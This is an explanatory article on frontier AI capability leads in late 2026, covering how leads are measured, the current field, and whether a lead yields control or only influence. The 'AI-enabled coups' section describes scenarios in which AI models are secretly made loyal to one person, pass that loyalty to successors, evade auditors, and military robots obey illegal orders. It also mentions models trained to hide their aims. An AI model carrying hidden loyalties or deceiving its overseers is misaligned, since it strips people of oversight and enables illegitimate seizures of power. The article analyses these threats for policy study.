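# Capability leads in frontier AI: what they confer, how they are measured and whether they can be limited

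## What a capability lead is and who holds one

A capability lead is how far one developer's or country's best artificial intelligence (AI) model is ahead of another's. These models are mostly large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and other data and can then write, reason, program and carry out long tasks on a computer. The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given date, whether or not the public can use them. As of December 2026, three US companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, lead, and Chinese companies are some months behind.

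Politicians and executives disagree about the value of leading in AI. President Donald Trump opposes slowing AI development, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari reports in *AI slow down* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, considers the two major risks of AI to be the concentration of power in one person or company and humans losing control of the systems.

Power can be divided into influence and control. Influence is the ability to change what others choose, while they can still refuse, resist or catch up. Control is the ability to decide outcomes that others can neither refuse nor reverse. A company with the best programming model has influence over software firms, which prefer to buy from it but could still buy from a rival. The company can also be subject to others' power. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from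 its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The most extreme lead is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, one large enough to allow complete world domination.

### What leads are made of

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models. They measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* gives a rough estimate that the United States had about ten times as much compute as China in November 2025.

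A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. A single benchmark can no longer separate the best models once they all get nearly full marks, so Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Only the differences between models' scores on this scale are meaningful.

A model's weights are the numbers that its developer adjusts in training and that determine how it responds. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them, usually without the training data or code, and anyone with the necessary hardware may download and run them. The weights of Kimi K3, a Chinese model from July 2026, fill about 1.56 terabytes. The Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites one recommendation of at least eight top-end chips to run it and another of 64 or more.

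Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so that it copies some of its abilities. It is one of several ways followers benefit from a leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the word "drafting" instead, from cycling, because a developer a few months behind can also reuse methods the leader has proved and buy the same training data after the price has dropped.

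Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable AI models, which then do the same. Developers already do part of this. Claude, Anthropic's family of models, writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Full recursive self-improvement, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it, would need systems that can build their own successors entirely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI cannot do that yet but may be able to soon. If it could, the company with the better model might also finish the next one sooner, and a small lead could grow.

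### One lead, three numbers

People state leads in different units, which cannot be converted precisely into one another. In an invented example, a model called Alder scores 160 on a benchmark scale on 1 December, and a rival's newly released model, Birch, scores 150. An older model from Alder's developer reached 150 on 1 June. Training Alder took 4 × 10^26 FLOP, and training Birch took 1 × 10^26.

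| Way of stating the lead | Calculation | Alder's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap | 160 − 150 | 10 points |
| Time lag | 1 June to 1 December | 6 months |
| Ratio of compute | 4 × 10^26 ÷ 10^26 | 4 to 1 |

All three measures can be converted into months. If the best score in the field has risen by an average of 15 points a year, ten points are worth eight months. That is two more than the dates give, because Alder's developer has lately improved faster than the average. If the compute behind the best model has grown fourfold each year, the compute ratio is worth twelve months. Birch's developer has done better than would be expected from its compute, perhaps through cleverer training or distillation.

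The score gap and the time lag can also change independently. If Alder's developer releases a successor on 2 December that scores 170, the score gap doubles. The time lag stays at six months, because it runs from the day the leader first reached Birch's score to the day Birch did. yaroslavvb (2026) applies this definition to real open-weight models in *How far behind is open-source AI?* and warns that it measures the gap at a particular level of capability, not the distance to the best model of the day.

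Real pairs can be messier than Alder and Birch. The US company xAI announced Grok 3 in February 2025, a month after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 3 took nearly 90 times as much training compute as R1, yet both score about 139 on the ECI. The comparison somewhat favors R1, because DeepSeek designed it to reason at length before answering, which raises scores without a bigger training run. Still, ranking the two by compute alone would give Grok 3 an enormous lead, even though their scores are about the same.

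The same thing happens with countries. The top US developers have roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, and the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, calculates that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. ChinaTalk compares that with a measured lag of about seven months and attributes most of the difference to distillation. The two figures are compatible, because the 13 months is a forecast of how far ahead US developers would be if nobody could copy them, while the seven months is how far ahead their released models have been.

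### The field in December 2026

The three leading companies released flagship models within ten days in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the 9th, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on the 17th, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th.

Which company is first depends on the test. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the ECI. Before GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Fable 5.2 passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take first place, with 65 points, on a different composite from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but judged it bad at software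 engineering. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* lists results in which Gemini 4 Carbon beat Fable 5.2 on a test of business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%.

A developer can therefore lead in one skill and trail in another. The previous generation of models shows this clearly because its scores are all on one scale. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the ECI and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164.

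As of early December, Anthropic and OpenAI seem about level at the top, with Google close behind and ahead on some tasks. Leading an index is also a modest achievement. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none, including the two index leaders, met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees.

Two more US developers, Meta and SpaceXAI, had models ahead of the best Chinese ones by September. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News that month, lists the main Chinese developers as Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's list shortly after its release in July, but it had fallen to ninth by mid-September because US companies had released newer models.

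Chinese developers are strongest in open-weight models, the best of which in early December is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The engineer Sebastian Raschka compared it with closed models on a scale that stays fixed over time. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary, reports his scores for 3 December as 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 337 about 93 days earlier. Some Chinese developers keep their best models closed. Alibaba, for example, launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without publishing the weights.

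### Three different leads

So far "lead" has covered both companies and countries. In November 2026 Amodei roughly estimated that one US frontier developer is seldom more than a few months ahead of the next, and that US models are seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Freedom Bunker reports the estimates from an essay in which Amodei was explaining why a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model was a real sacrifice, so Amodei had some reason to make the leads sound small. The statement doesn't include a method, but it does fit the public data. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

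One company's lead over another can disappear in a week, as Google's did in November when Fable 5.2 came out. The US lead over China did not change that week. Even if the United States is seven months ahead of China, no single US company can slow down for seven months and count on keeping its own lead, because a domestic competitor may be only weeks behind. A company that wants to use the national lead to slow down needs the others to slow down with it, either voluntarily or because a government makes them.

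Some claims about one country's lead over another have little to do with models. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reviews the reasons people give for thinking China is catching up, including its engineers, electricity, data and wide use of AI in business. Qian answers that these are mostly inputs or applications, and that several of them matter little to who would have the best model during a slowdown. Astral Codex Ten similarly distinguishes between compute, models and applications. A country can be far ahead in compute, slightly ahead in models and behind in applications.

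A developer's unreleased models can also have a lead over anything the public, and often the government, can examine. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to rush theirs out, and it adds two months to its estimate of the US lead for that reason. Anthropic's Mythos is the best documented case. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October 2026 that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Amodei meant the lead in the market. During those months, Anthropic had a better model than any its competitors' customers could try, and an outsider comparing released models would have missed that lead.

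Some models now fall between released and unreleased. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has vetted. OpenAI does the same with GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Governments may have access that the public lacks. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions reports that Anthropic placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, to work on offensive cyber operations.

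It is hard to know how much remains undisclosed. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* points out that neither the US and Chinese governments nor the companies in either country have an incentive to disclose their progress or constraints. Writing about Anthropic's latest delay, Tech Trenches complains more narrowly that the company's own documents are the only evidence for when training was due to start and when it will. The same problem applies to any claim about a model that outsiders cannot test.

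### What people disagree about

The deepest dispute is over whether a capability lead ends in control or in influence that others can limit. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models is supposed to become military domination, when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also decide who prevails. People who fear or want such domination usually answer that recursive self-improvement could turn a small lead into a large one. The outcome depends a good deal on whether they are right.

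A developer or country with a lead could try to extend it, or use some of it to make its models safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) admits to a tension, because the company in front has the most power to pull the others towards careful practice but also speeds everyone up by being in front. Others would prefer that nobody had a large lead.

Qian asked people in Washington who wanted the United States further ahead before it slowed down, "How far ahead is far ahead?" Nobody had a clear answer. Finding one would require a way to measure leads that includes models outsiders can't test, some idea of whether a six-month lead today will still be six months in a year, and a look at what the leaders of the past few years gained from being ahead. If some size of lead is too dangerous to allow, it also matters who would notice that a company had reached it and what they could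 make the company do.

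## The view that a large enough lead becomes control

People who think a lead can end in control accept that today's leads are only months long. They argue that months could be enough if AI progress became much faster, or if the people holding the lead used it to take over their own government. These two arguments rest on different assumptions.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom introduced the idea of a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014). The term describes an ability to dominate the world, so a project could have the advantage and choose not to use it, or try to use it and fail. Bostrom was mostly concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly every kind of thinking. A project that built a superintelligence a few months before its rivals might have time to stop them from building their own.

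*Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter hosted by Katja Grace, includes an estimate that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, since $1 billion times 10,000 is $10 trillion. Another participant thought the team could take over something smaller than the whole economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere. Christiano still agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could produce a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without fast change.

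The participants also argued about precedents. Cortés and Pizarro each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spanish soldiers, but disease and large numbers of local allies helped them. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs in 1945 and might have used them to dominate the world. One participant doubted that it could have, because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Neither case clearly shows that a technological lead is enough by itself.

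### Kokotajlo's argument from gradual progress

In 2019 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that a decisive advantage doesn't require a sudden jump. Even if AI were like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, with many competing projects, he saw at least a 30% chance that one project would become able to take over the world.

The argument starts from military history. The best warships of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and Kokotajlo thought a country 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered them all. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between about four months and three years. Technology projects often have leads of that size. A company might also keep its lead by hoarding its discoveries, because leaks and spying wouldn't speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still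 built its first bomb four years after the United States did.

Kokotajlo later withdrew the claim that the lead would probably last, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the original argument confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose one project has 100 secret ideas and its rival has ten. If the rival finds 30 ideas a year, it is three years behind. If everyone becomes ten times faster, the rival finds 300 a year, and the same gap of 90 ideas leaves it less than four months behind.

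Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars speeding up on a motorway ramp, three seconds apart. If each project keeps all its ideas secret, the distance between the cars grows, but the second stays three seconds behind. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally. The distance still grows slightly, but the time gap shrinks greatly.

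Despite the correction, Kokotajlo still believes that a short lead would be enough during fast progress and that such leads are common. One commenter asked whether the power to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas, which would make a shrinking time lag matter less, and Kokotajlo conceded that it might. Kokotajlo also thinks that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of several years of rapid progress would probably get a decisive advantage. By this reasoning, the leader's share of the world's research matters more than its lead in months.

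### Aschenbrenner's military argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the military case in 2024. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, says Aschenbrenner's essay and one by Amodei did the most to spread the idea of a race for AI dominance. He treats Amodei's "robust military superiority" and Aschenbrenner's "decisive economic and military advantage" as other names for Bostrom's concept.

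Aschenbrenner's main example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The US-led coalition had better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft, which Aschenbrenner considers a lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

Aschenbrenner then supposes that billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that pace, two or three years would bring at least as much progress as 20 or 30 years did before, so a country that far ahead in superintelligence would be as dominant as the coalition was. If AI systems improved themselves very quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough. Aschenbrenner also expects that the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, by finding its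 submarines and sabotaging its launchers with tiny drones. The argument depends on this ability, because a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons can refuse demands.

The Gulf War is good evidence that a technological lead of decades can win a conventional war. Aschenbrenner has much less evidence that automated research would produce decades' worth of usable new weapons in a few years, since armies also have to test, manufacture and learn to use them. Winning a war is also different from controlling a country afterwards. Mateusz points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but still failed to get the political outcome it wanted.

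Mateusz also separates two claims that advocates of racing often treat as one: that an AI could give a superpower a decisive advantage, and that the United States could build such an AI soon enough to justify the enormous investment. Someone can accept the first claim and still doubt that anyone will build such an AI in time for the present leads to matter.

A country that gained the advantage would have a reason to use it quickly. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post by Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, compares superintelligence with the US nuclear monopoly of the late 1940s. The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. The United States chose not to, and the Cold War followed. Alexander thinks the leader in AI might face the same choice but have less violent options, such as bloodless regime change.

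### The arithmetic of a growing gap

The idea that a short lead could become enormous comes from the mathematics of growth. Effective compute is the processing power behind a model, adjusted for better methods. A training method that gets the same result with half the processing doubles effective compute.

Suppose two developers follow the same path six months apart. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the leader always has about 3.2 times as much as the follower, because six months of growth multiplies it by the square root of ten. If it grows tenfold a month, the same six-month lag covers six tenfold increases, so the leader has a million times as much.

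Growth might also keep accelerating through recursive self-improvement. A simple model of this is

dC/dt = kC^(1+a)

where C is capability, t is time in years, and k and a are positive constants. If a were zero, capability would grow at the constant rate k. With a above zero, the growth rate rises as capability rises, and the solution is

C(t) = [ak(T − t)]^(−1/a)

which goes to infinity at a date T. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the model has to fail before T, but it describes how the gap behaves on the way. A follower L years behind has the capability that the leader had at time t − L. Dividing the leader's capability by the follower's gives

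((T − t + L)/(T − t))^(1/a)

The table gives this ratio for a lead of half a year and a = 1.

| Time left before T | Calculation | Leader's capability ÷ follower's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2.5 ÷ 2 | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 1 ÷ 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.05 years (about 18 days) | 0.55 ÷ 0.05 | 11 |

For most of the period the lead looks unimportant. The gap widens almost entirely at the end, so a small gap today is weak evidence that it will stay small.

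The result depends on three assumptions. First, the follower cannot copy the leader. If copying cut the lag from six months to one, the ratio half a year before T would be about 1.2 instead of 2. Second, the developers share no bottleneck. If both had to wait for the same new chips, the follower could catch up while the leader waited. Third, growth keeps accelerating. If capability levels off, the follower reaches the same level six months later, and the leader's advantage is temporary unless the leader has already used it to stop the follower.

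The best-argued of these is accelerating growth. In *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, says that progress will probably become faster than exponential once AI can do all of AI research. The group gives this as the main reason that a small lead could become decisive. This is a forecast, and RAND, a US research organisation, considers it unsettled whether early leads fade or become permanent. Even if the forecast is correct, it gives only the ratio of the leader's capability to a rival's, and nobody knows what ratio is enough to control the rival.

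### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether a country could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, by growing its economy much larger than all the others combined. Today's economies grow roughly exponentially, so an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same rate. AI that could do all mental and physical work would let a country turn output directly into more workers, and growth might then accelerate. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect this acceleration.

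Davidson uses the accelerating model with a = 1, which for an economy that starts at size Y0 gives

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Suppose one country's economy starts at size 2 and another's at size 1, with k set so that the larger economy's size goes to infinity after ten years. The larger economy is three times the size of the smaller after five years and 11 times after nine. Both economies follow the same equation, and the ratio between them grows only because the larger one started ahead.

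Trade changes the result, because countries that trade grow as a bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or alliance would need to start with more than half of world output. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share through its lead in AI, since Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would give the United States about 70%.

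Davidson thinks the strongest objection is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. The most profitable use of American AI might be to tell German workers how to build better robots in German factories, which would leave the robots and much of the knowledge in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that this would be easier if AI systems did all the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and rivals would have nobody to recruit as a spy.

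A single company would have a harder time. Davidson imagines one with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of factories and robots, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company had nine months before a rival caught up, its capital would have to double every month to overtake the rest of the world's, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson at first thought such fast doubling unlikely, but later judged it more plausible if AI had already gone through a period of rapid self-improvement.

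### AI-enabled coups

A company wouldn't have to defeat an army if it could take over a government that already had one. Kokotajlo imagined a company taking over the US government through lobbying, activism and trickery. Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar give a much more detailed account in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider future AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, hacking and political strategy, and can operate robots that replace soldiers.

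The report's argument begins with the fact that even dictators need other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire and officials can resign. A ruler whose soldiers and officials were loyal AI systems would no longer have that problem. The loyalty could be open. In one of the report's scenarios, a government rushes to buy military robots during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. Some of the robots then obey illegal orders.

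The head of an AI company could also order the company's AI researchers to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to the head, and those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors. If the armed forces later bought systems built this way, their equipment would obey the head of the company. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but the report describes today's deception as basic and easy to discover. It also predicts that detection methods will improve, so whether they could uncover secret loyalties by the time the systems reached the military is uncertain.

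A few people could also gain exclusive access to the best models. Developers already keep their best models internal for months, and those months would matter more if progress accelerated. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone would produce as much progress as the previous three years. In that case, a four-month lead would be like the gap between GPT-2, an early model that wrote short and often confused passages, and ChatGPT. People with that advantage could design weapons or hack into existing military robots. They might not need many, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

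The three dangers can reinforce one another, as in the report's story of a fictional Dr. Reeves, who runs a single US government AI project in 2030. Reeves replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to Reeves, then has them build hidden loyalty to Reeves into every later system. Outside experts test the systems but don't detect the loyalty, because the project's AI is so far ahead of theirs. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, military robots surround the White House and Reeves takes power.

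An inspector with much weaker AI may be unable to find a loyalty that a stronger AI has hidden, so a lead over auditors and regulators is as important here as a lead over competitors. Davidson and colleagues think the risk is much higher with one leading project, but still serious with several. They don't assume that the country is a democracy, or that its AI systems reliably do what their makers intend.

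Davidson and colleagues assume that AI will become far more capable than it was when they wrote. The dangers from open and secret loyalty also depend on governments and armies using such AI, but exclusive access would be dangerous even if they did not. Davidson and colleagues give reasons to expect that use, including military competition and leaders' interest in having obedient staff. They offer less support for the idea that a coup could extend to the whole world. Forethought suggests that whoever seized the leading AI country might eventually control other countries, but that would require the country to already have something close to a decisive strategic advantage.

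### Extreme concentration of power

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, proposes a definition that covers both coups and world domination. It defines power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. Extreme AI-driven power concentration occurs when AI allows one actor or a small group to severely disempower most people, "creating a self-reinforcing order that cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed".

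| Component | What has to happen | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | AI gives one or a few actors much more power than others | One developer's models improve themselves; a few companies control the chips; someone steals or seizes a model |
| Disempowerment | They use the power against the interests of most people | Coups, mass surveillance, economic dependence, control of information |
| Entrenchment | Others can no longer undo it | Loyal AI replaces officials and soldiers; the leader's advantage keeps growing; society cannot function without its AI |

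A capability lead is only one way of acquiring such power. Control of hardware is another, and a company could have much of the hardware without having the best model. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control more than two thirds of the world's AI compute.

The definition also differs from Bostrom's. A project that could dominate the world but chose not to would have a decisive strategic advantage without causing extreme concentration. A small group of governments or companies could cause extreme concentration together even if none of them could dominate the world alone.

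Entrenchment is the hardest component to establish. Stead and Hobbs list what has removed powerful people, including revolts by their allies, foreign rivals, the public's ability to withhold its labour, and death. In their account, loyal AI systems could replace the allies and the workers, a growing lead could keep foreign rivals weak, and AI systems could go on enforcing a leader's values after the leader died. Their framework includes no estimate of how likely this is. For the power to be permanent, AI would have to keep all of these checks from working for as long as the regime lasted.

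## The view that a lead gives influence that others can limit

Some people think a lead is very valuable but doubt that it ends in control. The country or company with the best models could become richer, design better weapons and negotiate better terms, but others could still refuse its demands. To prevent that, it would have to turn better models into lasting wealth, overcome rivals that have nuclear weapons or could sabotage its data centres, and get its own firms and armed forces to use the models well.

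### Turning a lead into lasting wealth

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for RAND, models two economies, a leader and a follower, in a world where AI can do any job a person can. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if its early lead compounds until the follower can do nothing to restore the balance.

Most technological leads have not worked like that. In a Substack post also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives the example of industrial Britain, which tried to keep its monopoly on machinery. Other countries copied the machines anyway, further improvements brought Britain smaller gains, and the lead eroded. The model is a way to ask what would have to be different about AI for a lead not to erode.

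It tracks four gaps between the leader and the follower.

| Gap | What it measures | What widens it | What narrows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | How good the AI is | Learning from use; AI that improves AI | Copying and the follower's own research |
| Deployment | How much of the economy's work AI does | Better AI | Imitation; a shortage of hardware |
| Hardware | Chips, data centres and power | Income spent on more hardware | The follower's own building |
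| Capital | Other machinery and buildings | Higher income to invest | Wear and tear |

Each gap is a logarithm, so zero means that the two sides are equal and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Suppose hardware is plentiful and the leader's initial head start is over. With the signs rearranged for easier reading, the technology gap x and the deployment gap z change as follows:

dx/dt = −px + bz

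dz/dt = −qz + rx

Here p and q are the rates at which the follower closes the two gaps, b is how much the leader's AI improves through use, and r is how much better AI increases its use. If p and q are positive, the lead fades when

pq > br

and grows when br is the larger. If the follower closes each gap at a rate of 0.2 a year, pq is 0.04. When b and r are both 0.1, br is 0.01 and the lead fades. When they are both 0.3, br is 0.09 and it grows. Industrial Britain was in the first situation, because other countries copied its machines faster than its experience of using them improved them.

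AI could be different if p were negative. The leader's AI would then improve its successors faster than the follower could copy them, and the lead would grow even if nobody learned anything from deployment.

Scarce hardware slows the leader at first, since it can run only as much AI as its chips and power supply allow. But it can spend its extra income on hardware that the follower can't afford. If investment in other capital keeps up, the lead in this case fades when

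p(s − m) > bm

provided that m is smaller than s. Here s is the rate at which the follower closes the hardware gap, and m is how strongly extra income turns into new hardware. With p and s at 0.2 and b at 1, the highest value Sytsma considers, the lead starts to grow once m passes about 0.033. On Sytsma's scale that is like putting about 3% of national output into AI infrastructure every year. JPMorganChase cites an estimate that US firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025, or about 1.6% of US output. The two measures don't match exactly, but the necessary spending is not absurdly far from what firms already do.

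Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, with head starts of three months to two years. The lead faded in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader ended up with at least 100 times the follower's income. In the rest the gap was growing, but so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start made a 100-fold gap more likely but hardly changed how often the lead faded.

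These shares are not probabilities, because Sytsma drew the values evenly from wide ranges, and the range for the technology term meant that more than 60% of the simulations had self-improving AI from the start. Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had self-improving AI. Nearly four in five of the simulations with it reached that gap, compared with about one in 20 of those without.

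The follower can also act to limit the lead. Sytsma tested a package of measures that a follower could use to deny the leader chips, slow its learning and make it harder to turn income into hardware. When the follower began a strong version after the leader had become five times as rich, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without self-improvement but only 12% of cases with it. Starting weaker measures earlier generally worked better than starting strong ones late.

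So the economic limit seems fairly robust unless AI speeds up its own development faster than rivals can copy the results. People who expect a lead to give control usually predict this, and the accelerating growth they describe corresponds to a negative p. Even with a negative p, a 100-fold gap took a median of about ten years to appear in the simulations, although the fastest case took three. The simulations leave out alliances, wars and AI that escapes its owners' control.

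### Why a poorer country can refuse

A 100-fold income gap would not necessarily give the leader control. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet they can't make its government give up what it cares about most. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment used this example in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, recorded in November 2025.

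They argue that nuclear deterrence explains this. A country has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to devastate the attacker in return. Once both sides have this capability, the outcome of a confrontation depends less on which is stronger than on which is willing to run the greater risk. A weaker country will usually run more risk to save its territory or its government than a stronger one will run to take them.

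An AI leader could try to remove this protection by destroying all of its rival's weapons at once, cutting the communications that carry the order to fire, or shooting down whatever the rival launched. AI would help with all three. It could combine faint signals from sonar, satellites and magnetic sensors to find submarines, search satellite images for the trucks that carry Russian and Chinese missiles, and find ways to hack into command networks.

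Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that this would be enough. Seawater blocks radar, modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other, and one submarine may carry up to 200 warheads. A country can hide missile trucks with roadside netting and decoys, which don't require advanced AI. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if the commander concludes that an attack has destroyed the country, so even silencing the government might not prevent a response.

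The attacker also needs almost perfect results. Suppose a rival has 100 submarines and mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per target, it rises to about 90%, which still leaves a one in ten chance of retaliation.

The attacker also couldn't know that its figures were right. It can test a missile or a sensor, but it can't rehearse finding and destroying a real opponent's entire arsenal while that opponent tries to hide it. Trying out malware on the rival's command network might look like the start of a war. The attacker would have to use a simulation, and it would know little about the secret network it was simulating. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's output on the location of all of China's nuclear weapons enough to stake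 the country on it.

Experts disagree about how much of a rival's nuclear arsenal a country must be able to destroy to gain an advantage. Most academics who study deterrence think that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would be almost useless, because the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. US policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20. A leader who took that view might threaten a rival without being certain of destroying all its weapons.

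Winter-Levy and Lalwani conclude that large gains in wealth and conventional military strength won't let a country dominate a nuclear-armed rival as long as second-strike capabilities survive, and that these capabilities probably will. They also warn that frightened governments might build more warheads or let junior officers launch them, either of which could make an accident more likely.

The best reply is that AI could make a disarming strike affordable. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that such a strike has always been possible in principle but too expensive. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defence can't keep up. If AI cut the leader's price to $100,000 while its rival still paid $1 million per missile, the leader could afford a shield against whatever survived its first strike. Pimpale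 thinks AI could reduce the cost of military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader could then build tens of thousands of space-based interceptors, along with radar satellites and underwater drones to follow submarines.

The evidence for a tenfold reduction is weaker than the argument for it. Pimpale uses the accounts of two US rocket companies, where research and development makes up 28% to 48% of spending and administration and sales another 21% to 22%. If AI made all of that free, the remaining production costs would still be 31% to 51% of the original total, and they would have to fall by roughly 70% to 80% to reach a tenfold reduction. Pimpale expects savings there too, from cheaper components and automated engineering work, but a fall of that size seems hard to achieve without the advances in robotics that the forecast leaves out.

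A rival would also see thousands of satellites going up and have time to respond. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a blog post, argues that responding would help a country without comparable AI only temporarily, because it could not keep strengthening its forces fast enough. Winter-Levy is more worried about a lead that nobody can see. If AI suddenly let the United States make much better use of the intelligence it already collects, its rivals might not realise they needed to hide their weapons better.

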